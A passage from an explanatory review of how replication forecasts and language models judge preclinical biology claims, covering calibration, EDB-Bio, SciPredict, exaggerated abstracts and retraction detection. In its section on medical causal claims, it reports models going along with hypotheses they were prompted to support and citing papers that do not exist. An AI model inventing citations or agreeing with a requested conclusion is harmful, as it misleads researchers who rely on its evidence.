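The forecasts tracked this ratio, so experts seem to favour experiments that yield a lot of information from a simple procedure. A program could calculate the same ratio. However, Fanelli and colleagues compared it only with the forecasts because the outcomes were not yet ready, so they could not say whether it identifies sound findings.

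In the cancer project, the size of the original effect was the clearest sign of whether a finding would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that smaller effects replicated less often than larger ones, especially in animals, and that none of five other candidate explanations had strong support. Even effect size is hard to use, because small experiments exaggerate effects. To correct for this, a planner would need to know the sample size and the variation among samples, but Errington and colleagues rarely found these data publicly available.

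### Weighting claims by who made them

In 2022, Alexander Belikov, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans tried to automate this kind of judgement for gene regulation. Their method starts with two programs, GeneWays and Literome, which read abstracts and extract claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another. GeneWays was right about what a paper claimed 95% of the time. Literome found far more claims but was right only 25% of the time. An expert had to throw out one well-known pair of genes from Literome's results because all 150 extracted claims about the pair were wrong or ambiguous.

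They then compared the claims with LINCS L1000, the programme of robot experiments that Danchev and colleagues had used to check claims about drugs. In the relevant experiments, scientists made human cells overexpress one gene and measured how other genes responded. The average response across cell types, doses and times served as the correct answer.

A statistical model then identified which features of a claim's history were associated with its being correct. Claims were more likely to be correct when they belonged to a large cluster of related claims, had a long history, and were supported by several separate research communities. They were less likely to be correct when one community dominated the topic, or when the supporting papers shared authors, institutions and references. The reputation of the journal and the institution made no difference.

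The last step combines all the papers on a pair of genes by Bayes' rule. Suppose three papers by overlapping authors report that gene A raises the activity of gene B, and the model gives each a 55% chance of being right. A fourth paper, from an unconnected laboratory, reports that A lowers B's activity, and the model gives it an 80% chance. Starting from even odds, the first three papers multiply the odds in favour of "raises" by (0.55/0.45)³, or about 1.8, and the fourth divides them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The chance that A raises B's activity is then about 31%, whereas a simple majority vote would have favoured "raises".

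Each score below is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, for example a correct claim above an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model predicts | GeneWays claims | Literome claims |
|---|---|---|
| Whether gene A affects gene B at all | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| If it does, whether a given claim has the right direction | 0.77 | 0.74 |
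| Whether A raises or lowers B, from all the claims together | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The result in the second row is impressive for a method that ignores how scientists did the experiments. But it covers only pairs with a clear effect in the robot data (580 for GeneWays). A planner must first know whether blocking protein K affects cartilage at all, and the model barely beat guessing on that kind of question. The third row is lower than the second because scientists repeatedly study a few popular pairs, leaving most pairs with too few papers to combine.

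The method supports the idea that a reader can correct for shared errors by noticing which papers depend on each other. It also needed thousands of experimental results to learn how to make that correction. *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist* (2022), a commentary in the same journal, took the work as a sign of how important independent tests of published claims are. The robot data are as imperfect a standard for checking claims here as they were for the claims about drugs.

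### Programs that forecast replications

More recent prediction programs have mostly learned from the social sciences, where more replications are available. The Center for Open Science ran a public contest in 2025 and 2026 in which teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. The contest used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a program that answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

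The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes uneven progress in predicting which claims will replicate. In the first round, which used 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, none of the ten teams beat the baseline score of 0.25. In the second, which used 130 similar claims, all 15 teams beat it. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on these two rounds, reports that the median chance of ranking a claim that replicated above one that didn't rose from 53% to 66%. The third round moved to research on health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams beat the baseline.

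The programs could still distinguish claims that were more likely to replicate from those that were less likely. In the second round, 78% of the claims they rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the third, the figures were 61% and 29%, but the programs overestimated how likely their top-rated claims were to replicate. One possible reason is that they had learned from rounds in which more than half of the claims replicated, whereas only 46% did in the third. The third round had just 41 claims, so the overestimate may also be partly due to chance.

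Sorting claims this well would be useful. If a plan needs five independent claims and 55% of claims replicate, the chance that all five do is 5%. If all five come from a group in which 78% replicate, the chance is 29%. With the third round's figures, it rises from 2% to only 8%. But a planner can't always pick its claims from the top fifth, because the five have to fit together.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems built to predict how experts would rate claims. They matched the spread of the experts' ratings modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had some success by having language models answer in place of the human participants, but they tested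 only 14 studies. Their method also has no obvious equivalent for experiments on mice.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people and small trading programs buy and sell contracts that paid out according to whether a study replicated, so the price served as a forecast. The programs, trained on 402 earlier replications, used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, its authors and where it appeared. Human traders could read the paper. On 30 new studies, the mixed markets mostly did as well as markets of programs alone, or better, but they did worse in marketing and education.

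Of those 402 replications, 252 were in psychology and none were in laboratory biology. The cancer and Brazilian projects together produced usable repeats of only 95 experiments, with very different methods. So a program that works on surveys might do badly on cell cultures, and biologists have few results to test this with.

### Papers that somebody made up

Some papers report experiments that never happened. Companies known as paper mills fabricate manuscripts and sell them to scientists who need publications. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) reports that more than 400,000 suspected paper mill articles have appeared in the past 20 years.

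In that study, researchers trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and of genuine papers. According to EMJ's *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake*, the model was 91% accurate and flagged 261,245 of about 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%. That headline overstates the evidence. QUT (2026), the university of one of the researchers, stresses that the flagged papers are not confirmed fraud and that specialists should check them.

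The true share of fabricated papers depends heavily on how often the model flags genuine ones. Suppose it catches 91% of fabricated papers. If it flags 9% of genuine papers, about 1% of the literature is fabricated and most flagged papers are genuine. If it flags 4% of genuine papers, the fabricated share is about 7%, and if it flags 1%, about 10%. An overall accuracy of 91% doesn't distinguish between these cases.

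A planner could still give flagged papers less weight, and would lose little by doing so when others report the same finding. Fabricated papers are relatively easy to screen for because the companies that produce them reuse templates, which leaves traces in the wording. Cell line contamination that an honest scientist hasn't noticed has little effect on how they write, so a similar model would have fewer signs of it to detect.

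### Claims that nobody followed up

In the fly literature, the best sign that a finding was sound was that another laboratory had published evidence on the same claim. In September 2026 the US National Institutes of Health made such evidence easier to find by launching Linked Discoveries, an experimental tool that shows the publications most closely related to a given paper, including replication studies, and marks retractions. It covers more than 29 million publications. It doesn't show whether a finding replicated. ReproSci's experts took years to judge this for 400 papers, but a language model could read the related papers and attempt a judgment.

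No such tool can help when the related papers don't exist, as is usual in some fields. The sample that Danchev and colleagues assembled contains 64,412 findings on 51,292 claims about drugs and genes. After counting one finding for each claim, only 13,120 remain, so at most 13,120 claims have a second finding and at least 74% rest on a single one.

A lack of published follow-up is hard to interpret. Other researchers may have had no interest in the claim, accepted it and moved on, or tried to build on it, failed and published nothing. Lemaitre and colleagues think a lack of follow-up is most suspicious when the original paper appeared in a leading journal, where many people would have noticed it. Suppose that half of all claims are false and that, within ten years, 90% of true claims in leading journals attract published evidence, compared with 60% of false ones. A claim in a leading journal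 that has attracted none by then has a 20% chance of being true. If the figures for an obscure journal are 50% and 30%, the chance is 42%.

The fly claims had all had more than a decade to attract a follow-up, but a paper from last year has had hardly any time, so its lack of follow-up means almost nothing, wherever it appeared. Yet someone looking for a new drug target will be most interested in recent claims, because other companies have probably already pursued the well-confirmed ones. If the first paper on protein K came out last spring, a planner would have to judge it by its methods, its effect size and what researchers in other fields know about K. Fly experts with decades of laboratory experience had much the same kinds of evidence about the 14 claims that were easy to test, and seven of those claims were wrong.

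## How current language models judge biological evidence

Apparently nobody has published a test of how well current language models predict which preclinical claims will hold up when someone repeats the experiment, so these models might judge untested claims better or worse than the fly experts did. Existing tests measure related skills, such as forecasting a measurement, reading an exaggerated abstract or recognising a retracted paper.

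A model can do badly at these tasks because of inherited error, meaning that it has learned a false claim from published papers, such as that protein K drives cartilage loss. It can also do badly because of poor calibration, a mismatch between the probabilities it gives claims and how often those claims turn out true. For example, if a model gives many claims a 30% chance and half of them turn out true, it is poorly calibrated, whether or not it has learned anything false. Someone with a record of past outcomes can fix this by raising every 30% to 50%. The same adjustment can't remove the error about K, because it changes all claims with the same stated probability in the same way.

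### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, also used in the replication-forecasting contests, depends on the exact probabilities a model assigns, and lower scores are better. Ranking accuracy, or AUROC, is the chance that the model places a true hypothesis above a false one, so only the order of the probabilities affects it.

A model can rank hypotheses perfectly and still get a poor Brier score. Suppose it gives 30% and 20% to two hypotheses that turn out true, and 10% and 5% to two that turn out false. Its ranking accuracy is 1, because it ranked every true hypothesis above every false one. But its Brier score is (0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.05²)/4, or about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every hypothesis 50%. Probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% would produce the same ranking and a Brier score of 0.025.

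### Forecasting a measurement from related ones

EDB-Bio, a large test from the AI company Edison Scientific, produced a similar result. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) turned three public data collections into 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. Each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a particular cancer cell line, that a cell line needs a certain gene to grow, or that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a given direction. The model is given up to 16 related results, mixed with some irrelevant ones, and outputs the probability that a measurement it hasn't been shown supports the hypothesis.

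One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene *LINC00342* in the SNU-1 cell line. In the evidence, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cell line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin cell line. A different drug had no effect on the gene in SNU-1, and the other three results were unrelated. The hidden measurement supported the hypothesis, but the evidence seems too weak for anyone to have been confident of that beforehand.

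Igoe and colleagues tested two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, in July and August 2026. They also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3, on the outcomes and called the result Ibis0. One version of Ibis0 states a probability in text, and another, the classifier, outputs a single number instead. The last column of the table shows the Brier score after the team rescaled each model's probabilities using known outcomes.

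| Forecaster | Brier score | Ranking accuracy | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | does not apply |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, probability in text | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked about three out of four pairs correctly, so its judgments contained some useful information. However, its probabilities were less accurate overall than answering 50% every time. The same was true of GPT-5.6-Sol.

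### Why the probabilities were too low

The frontier models mostly erred by stating probabilities that were too low. One would expect the opposite error from a model that had learned the optimism of published papers.

The test's design offers a partial explanation. In the full drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, and cell lines need the gene in 9.7% of gene–line pairs. The team chose its hypotheses so that half were true, but the standard instructions did not mention this. If a model starts with the usual 9% probability that such a hypothesis is true, evidence that triples the odds will raise its estimate to 23%. That estimate is reasonable in biology at large, but the starting probability in this test was 50%, so the right answer would be 75%.

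The results for human genetics fit this explanation. The hypotheses came from a catalogue that consists largely of significant associations, so more of them are likely to be true. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 there, its only result better than 0.25, compared with 0.338 for drug responses and 0.292 for gene knockouts. But when the team told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse, so a wrong starting point can't be the whole problem.

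Rescaling worked much better. For each model and kind of data, the team used half of the test hypotheses to fit two numbers that stretch and shift the probabilities, then applied them to the other half. This removed most of the frontier models' disadvantage. Rescaling leaves the ranking of the hypotheses essentially unchanged, so the improvement came almost entirely from better calibration. A planner could do the same with its own model if it had a few hundred comparable claims with known outcomes, but hardly anyone has that many for preclinical papers.

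### What training on outcomes taught the model

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 with rewards that are highest, on average, when a model gives the true probability. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, an answer of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, while an answer of 100% has one of 0.30. Over many hypotheses, this trains the model not to exaggerate. Ibis0 also learned to rank better than both frontier models, although it started well behind them. Before training, the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but after training the version that reasoned did slightly worse than the one that answered immediately.

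The team then trained classifiers on two kinds of data and tested them on the third. The table gives Brier scores.

| Kind of data tested | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two kinds | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Gene knockouts | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Human genetics | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on other data helped every time, almost entirely by improving calibration. Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over to the unfamiliar data, compared with practically none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. A planner trained on outcomes in cancer cells might therefore learn how cautious to be about cartilage claims overall, but not which of them to doubt.

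Even the caution may not carry over to real research. Half of the hypotheses were true in each of the three kinds of data, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for the transfer. A model could learn that about half of all hypotheses are true and apply that rate throughout the test. When a planner moves to a new field, the share of that field's claims that are true will be unknown.

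### Overreaction and the order of the evidence

The team revealed the results one at a time, measured how much each one changed a model's odds for a hypothesis, and compared that with the change the outcomes justified. Every model overreacted on average. Untrained Qwen3 overreacted most. When it multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by ten, the outcomes justified a factor of only about 1.35. For the same tenfold change by the classifier, the best forecaster overall, the justified factor was about 2.6. The version of Ibis0 that answers in text changed its odds by close to the right amount, and the frontier models fell between it and untrained Qwen3. Some of the apparent overreaction is noise, because a model that answers in text can give different numbers to the same question.

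A model that starts with too low a probability can overreact to evidence in both directions and still state probabilities that are too low. More evidence doesn't always improve forecasts. In the gene-knockout data, the frontier models' forecasts were not clearly better after 16 results than with the hypothesis alone.

To test whether order matters, the team placed one strong supporting result at different points among nine neutral ones. When the strong result came first, the classifier's odds were about 26% higher and Claude Opus 5's were about 6% lower. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no detectable effect. These distortions are small, and a planner could reduce them by shuffling the papers and averaging the answers.

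Another test paired a supporting result with the same measurement showing the opposite effect. If one alone doubles the odds and the other alone halves them, the two together should leave the odds unchanged. GPT-5.6-Sol came within about 6% of this kind of consistency. Claude Opus 5 was off by a factor of about 1.4, the classifier by 2.6 and untrained Qwen3 by more than five. GPT-5.6-Sol combined conflicting evidence most coherently but did not make the best forecasts.

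### Predicting a dataset is different from finding the truth

A hypothesis in EDB-Bio counts as true if the hidden measurement passes a threshold. That measurement comes from the same collection as much of the evidence, so both can have the same faults. For example, if a collection used MDA-MB-435 as a breast cancer line, the evidence and the hidden result would both come from melanoma cells, and a model that predicted the result would be scored as correct for a false statement about breast cancer.

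The test also removes much of what makes papers misleading. The models read summaries with effect sizes, p-values and sample sizes instead of abstracts by scientists who hoped for a particular result. In the drug data, 88% of the results shown as evidence were inconclusive, and journals would probably have published few of those on their own. The poor Brier scores are therefore evidence of poor calibration, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the models inherited errors from published papers.

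In human genetics, 53% of the hidden test measurements had also appeared as evidence somewhere in the training set. Igoe and colleagues removed these cases and found that the trained models' average Brier scores changed by at most 0.005, so the overlap doesn't explain the results. A bigger limitation is that they did not test newer models. They list GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, among the tools that helped with their research and writing, but report no results for it.

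### Forecasting new experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of studies published after March 2025, a cutoff meant to keep the answers out of their training data. Half of the 405 questions were about biology and the rest about physics and chemistry. The models saw the experimental setup but could not search the web. They answered 14–26% of the questions correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts. Random guessing would score lower because many questions required a number or a free-form answer. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would give about 10–13% overall.

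The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever their own ratings were. A company could act on the experts' confident predictions and test the other questions in the laboratory, but it could not use the models' ratings to decide which predictions to trust.

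The models, too, did better on questions that the experts had judged feasible, but they could not identify which of their own answers were correct. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, even though most of those facts were not new to the models. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell.

The two tests' findings on confidence are compatible. In *SciPredict*, the models were often highly confident in wrong answers. Igoe and colleagues call the models in EDB-Bio underconfident, but they mean only that more of the hypotheses were true than the models' probabilities implied. A model that gives a hypothesis a 5% chance can be underconfident in this sense and still be very confident that the hypothesis is false.

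The newest models tested in *SciPredict* were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test scores each prediction against the result the scientists reported, so if that result would not replicate, a model that predicted the more reliable result would be marked wrong.

BrainBench, a 2024 test by Luo and colleagues, asked models and neuroscientists to tell original results from altered versions. A model does well if it picks the published version, whether or not the finding is true. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later rerun with versions of GPT-2, a small and old model, trained on neuroscience. These models matched or exceeded the human experts, and those trained on the text in reverse order did about as well as those trained on it forwards. This suggests that success on BrainBench may depend largely on statistical patterns in how neuroscientists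 write up their results. Such patterns can help a model predict what a paper will report, but they would help just as much if the finding were false.

### Null results are still mostly untested

A system that has learned from a literature short of null results might expect too many experiments to work. Chauhan estimates that a system that retrieves papers, writes a synthesis and then reviews its own output will overweight positive evidence by a factor of 2.18. This figure is the product of three assumed multipliers, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which Chauhan chose with related research in mind and says are not measurements of a working system. The paper also says that Amgen confirmed 11 studies, when it confirmed six.

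*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test of whether language models have inherited the bias of the literature. Models would read the starting information for 200–500 completed clinical trials from a public registry and estimate each trial's chance of success. Models with the bias should be too optimistic about the trials that failed. Registries list trials whose results never reached a journal, so the test could cover some of the evidence that papers omit. The proposal includes an expected finding but no results.

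The closest existing evidence is from EDB-Bio, where most of the false drug and gene hypotheses were false because the experiment had found no clear effect. Frontier models tested on it erred towards expecting no effect. This counts against the idea that they expect every experiment to succeed, at least when they are shown several null results. They might behave differently when given a published abstract that mentions only the positive result.

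### Exaggeration in the text

The best evidence that models adopt errors from what they read comes from tests using clinical trial abstracts. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 30 abstracts that made cancer treatments sound better than they were, although the trials had found no significant benefit on their main measure. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without this exaggeration, which they called spin, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A". Human experts who read the exaggerated versions had rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who read the rewritten versions. The exaggeration raised all 22 models' ratings by more than that.

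Because both versions describe the same trial, most of this shift is error the model inherited from the original's overstatement of the result. The comparison is imperfect because at least one of the neutral versions added unfavourable results that the original had left out, which justified a somewhat lower rating.

The models could often recognise the exaggeration when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet even the models that detected spin well were swayed by it more than the experts were. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect. Among other approaches, they tried telling the model whether the abstract contained spin. A planner could check each abstract for exaggeration before judging the treatment. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help.

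Models also exaggerate claims when they summarise papers. Chauhan cites Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who found that language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases, and that the models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to do this. A model that turns a mouse result into a statement about patients may introduce an error that was not in the paper.

### Retracted papers

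A retraction is one of the few explicit corrections in the literature. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. The articles had received a great deal of public attention, and journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified the article as not retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%.

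The models had learned something about the retractions, because all three correctly identified the same 14 articles, when chance would have produced less than one such match. But their explanations were usually partly or entirely wrong. When they answered that an article had not been retracted, the reason given was often that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

False alarms were rare, at 28 in about 49,000 answers on valid articles. Even so, a planner could not rely on the alarms. If journals had retracted 200 of the 100,000 papers in a field, a model that recognised 15% of the retractions would flag 30 retracted papers and about 57 valid ones, so roughly two flags in three would be wrong. The models were no better at finding grounds for retraction themselves. When Thelwall asked them for clear errors in published articles, they reported errors in most of the articles,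 and Gemma reported them in nearly all.

These results show that models often miss a correction, but not that they treat the retracted claim as true. Thelwall asked about each paper's status, not its findings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example of a model treating such a claim as true, in which the small open model Olmo 3 7B answered confidently without taking later corrections into account. A single example can't show how common this is.

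Failure to recognise retracted papers is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED" in their titles, and models given the full text recognised them as retracted in eight of nine answers. A planner could check every paper against a retraction database before using it, instead of relying on memory. It would still miss the much larger number of unreliable papers that nobody has retracted.

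### Unsupported medical claims

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 17 statements of the form "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the statements to be supported and six unsupported. Most models accepted all 11 supported statements but rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. Accepting every statement would have given a score of 11 out of 17. Five models scored 12, and the best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 14.

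The study can't show that the models inherited these errors from published papers, because Ahmed and colleagues did not trace the wrongly accepted statements to papers that had made the same claims. Many of the papers that the models cited in support did not exist, so they can't have been the source of the errors. None of Mistral's 46 citations was a real paper, and Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48 citations.

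The instructions may also have encouraged the models to agree. They told each model to imagine being a medical researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis", and asked for the three strongest articles if such evidence existed. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study, missed almost half of the supported statements, so not every model went along with the request. But a planner that asks its model for evidence in favour of blocking protein K risks the same tendency to agree. Asking a separate copy of the model for evidence against blocking it would take little extra compute.

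## What only new experiments can correct, and whether that confines a planner

A second copy of a model can find evidence against blocking protein K only if that evidence already exists. It may be in a paper that the first copy overlooked, or in a public dataset that nobody has searched for K. If it is in neither, somebody has to run a new experiment, which takes time, money and usually other people. How far a planner can get alone therefore depends on which errors it can correct without a laboratory.

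### Reading, reanalysis and new experiments

Some errors need only wider reading. Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language-model programs propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, suggested the melanoma drug binimetinib for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report that a very low concentration halved cell viability in three of the four leukaemia cell lines they tested. From this alone, a planner might conclude that the drug would help patients. But an earlier phase II trial had given it by itself to heavily treated leukaemia patients, and it had shown limited efficacy. Anyone who finds the trial report can correct the conclusion. (Co-Scientist proposed the drug for patients who had not yet had any treatment, and the trial does not settle whether it would work for them.)

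Existing data can reveal other errors. Two kinds of data are especially useful for checking causal claims. In a perturbation screen, scientists switch thousands of genes off or on and record how cells respond. Human genetics provides a natural experiment, because some people inherit a variant that makes a protein more or less active throughout their lives.

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific that analyses datasets and searches the literature in repeated cycles, used existing data to reject one of its own ideas. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kosmos* how the system looked for reasons why neurons in one region of the brain are among the first that Alzheimer's disease damages. In data from mice of different ages, it found that the gene *Atp10a* gradually becomes less active in these neurons. The gene encodes a flippase, an enzyme that moves fat molecules from one side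 of the cell membrane to the other. Kosmos considered whether other flippases make up for the loss, but rejected this hypothesis because the same data showed that nine other flippase genes had also become less active.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar system that tested hypotheses against a perturbation screen and human-genetics data. A computational biologist who worked with it found its negative results helpful for deciding what to pursue. But reanalysis can introduce new errors. The system sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which produced groups that made no biological sense. Separate auditing programs later found the mistake.

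Existing data can't answer a question if nobody measured the right thing. In another Kosmos study, mice with cooled brains had higher levels of some nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. But the data showed only the amount of each substance at one moment, not how fast cells were making it. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion is not definitive. To settle it, someone would have to measure those rates in new animals.

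A claim about liver scarring shows how even agreement between two experiments can mislead a reader. Drugs that block the protein EZH2 had reduced scarring in two mouse models, so one of the scientists behind Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, chose it as a promising target. The team then tested an EZH2 blocker in organoids grown from human cells, and it did not reduce scarring. A careful reader of the mouse papers would have had good reason to expect success. (Organoids are not patients either, so the mice could still turn out to be the better guide.)

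An error can become easier to correct once somebody publishes the test that exposed it, as happened with MDA-MB-435. Outside readers still can't use Amgen's 47 failed replications, because the studies remain unnamed.

### What one test is worth

Suppose a laboratory tests 200 claims, each with a 50% chance of being true. Its experiments have a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5%. About 100 of the claims are true, and 80 of them pass. The other 100 are false, and five of them pass. So 80 of the 85 claims that pass (94%) are true, as are 20 of the 115 that fail (17%).

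Now suppose the knee plan needs five claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, and that the planner has alternatives for each one. Whenever a test fails, the planner moves on to an alternative, such as another protein in place of protein K, and it stops when each step has one successful test. Since 42.5% of tests succeed, it needs 2.35 tests per step on average, or about 12 for the whole plan. A claim that passes its test has a 94% chance of being true, so the chance that all five are true is 0.94⁵, or 74%, compared with 3% before any testing.

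The alternatives are essential. If the plan works only with K and C, the chance that all five tests succeed is 1.4%. The tests would still be useful because they would usually show the planner that it should give up, but they would not produce a working plan.

The 74% also depends on the quality of the tests. The table compares that figure with the results for less favourable cases and for a stricter rule that requires each claim to pass twice.

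| Conditions | Average number of tests | Chance that all five claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 3% |
| One success per claim, power 0.8 | 12 | 74% |
| Two successes per claim, power 0.8 | 22 | 98% |
| One success per claim, power 0.29 | 29 | 45% |
| One success per claim, power 0.8, shared fault | 10 | 27% |
| Two successes per claim, power 0.8, shared fault | 18 | 25% |

If an experiment is designed to have a power of 0.8 at the published effect size, but the true effect is half that size, its power falls to 0.29. Effects shrank so much in the replication projects that many of the planner's tests might have power this low or lower unless it uses more animals than the published effect sizes suggest.

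The last two rows assume that one false claim in five always passes because every test of it shares a fault, such as an antibody that binds the wrong protein. A second test then does slightly more harm than good, because some true claims fail it and these false ones never do. The planner also finishes sooner than it would without the fault, and it cannot detect the fault from its results. Changing the method helps more than repeating the test. King, who designed some of the first robot scientists, recommends in his survey that independent laboratories reproduce the results of automated ones.

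All these figures depend on the optimistic assumption that the alternatives are as promising as the planner's first choices. They also depend on the planner being able to replace one claim without affecting the others. But a new target protein would probably need a new compound, and the planner would have to assess from scratch whether that compound reaches the cartilage.

Bayer's checks sometimes took three or four staff six to twelve months. At that rate, twelve tests would take 18 to 48 person-years. If the planner worked on all five steps at once, it would need four or five rounds of testing on average, which would take roughly two to five years at Bayer's pace. These estimates are high, because Bayer was describing some of its more laborious projects and each involved more than one experiment. A chemist might find out in days whether C blocks K in a test tube.

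Tests that AI systems design themselves may also have less power and a higher error rate than assumed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes underpowered experiments and missing estimates of variation as widespread. Some systems change several things at once and attribute the result to the one being tested. If poor design let 20% of false claims pass instead of 5%, the chance that the whole plan is sound would fall from 74% to 33%.

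### Choosing the next test

A planner can't test everything, so it needs a rule for what to test next. A common one is expected information gain, the amount by which a test is expected to reduce uncertainty. For a claim with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the planner is certain. To calculate the expected gain, the planner works out the uncertainty that would remain after a success and after a failure, averages the two according to how likely each outcome is, and subtracts the average from the present uncertainty. For the claim at 50%, a success leaves 0.32 bits and a failure leaves 0.67, so the gain is

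1 − (0.425 × 0.32 + 0.575 × 0.67) ≈ 0.48 bits

The same test of a claim at 95% would yield only 0.09 bits, because the planner already expects it to be true.

The rule also helps when several explanations compete. Suppose exactly one of eight equally likely genes causes an effect, and an error-free test can show whether a chosen group contains that gene. Testing a single gene yields 0.54 bits of information on average, while testing four together yields one bit. Three group tests will always identify the gene, but testing one gene at a time takes more than four tests on average. Adam, a robot scientist built by King and his colleagues to study yeast genes, worked on a related principle. It listed competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probabilities.

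A planner should consider how long each test takes as well as how many bits it yields. Suppose the planner has no alternatives to K and C, and two claims remain untested, each at 50%. Testing whether C reaches the cartilage takes one week, and testing whether blocking K protects a living joint takes 26. Both tests yield 0.48 bits. If the planner starts with the short test and abandons the plan after a failure, it will need about 12 weeks on average, compared with about 26 if it starts with the long one.

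The rule has a weakness when the planner is trained on the literature, because the planner calculates the expected gain from its own probabilities. If hundreds of papers have led it to assign 99% probability to a false claim, it will expect a test to yield only about 0.02 bits and will fund other experiments instead. Overconfidence would therefore steer it away from some of the errors it most needs to find. Language models may also overestimate how much they would learn from a test, since Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested overreacted to new results on average.

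A planner also has to think of tests that could show that its idea is wrong. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested 26 language models by giving them the background to recent papers and asking for hypotheses. Every model was far less likely than the human scientists to propose that an expected effect would be absent. A system with this tendency may never consider that blocking K might do nothing, even though a "No-Go" experiment should check that possibility first.

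### How AI proposals fared at the bench

Several teams have tested proposals that language models drew largely from the literature. The results show how often such ideas survive a first experiment, but not how often a complete plan would work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between making a good proposal, carrying out an experiment and confirming a result physically, and notes that a successful software run confirms nothing by itself.

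For the leukaemia work, Co-Scientist ranked existing drugs, and oncologists picked five from its top 30. Three of the five reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence in this cancer. This time the system received no expert feedback and no data on which genes cancer cells depend on, so the result is better evidence of what it could do with the literature. Experts chose three drugs, and only KIRA6 worked. It was 18 times more potent in one leukaemia line than in a line of non-cancerous cells. But two other leukaemia lines needed five to ten times as much KIRA6 as the non-cancerous cells for the same effect.

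The team also tested seven drug combinations. In one cell line, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effect, while in another they sometimes weakened it.

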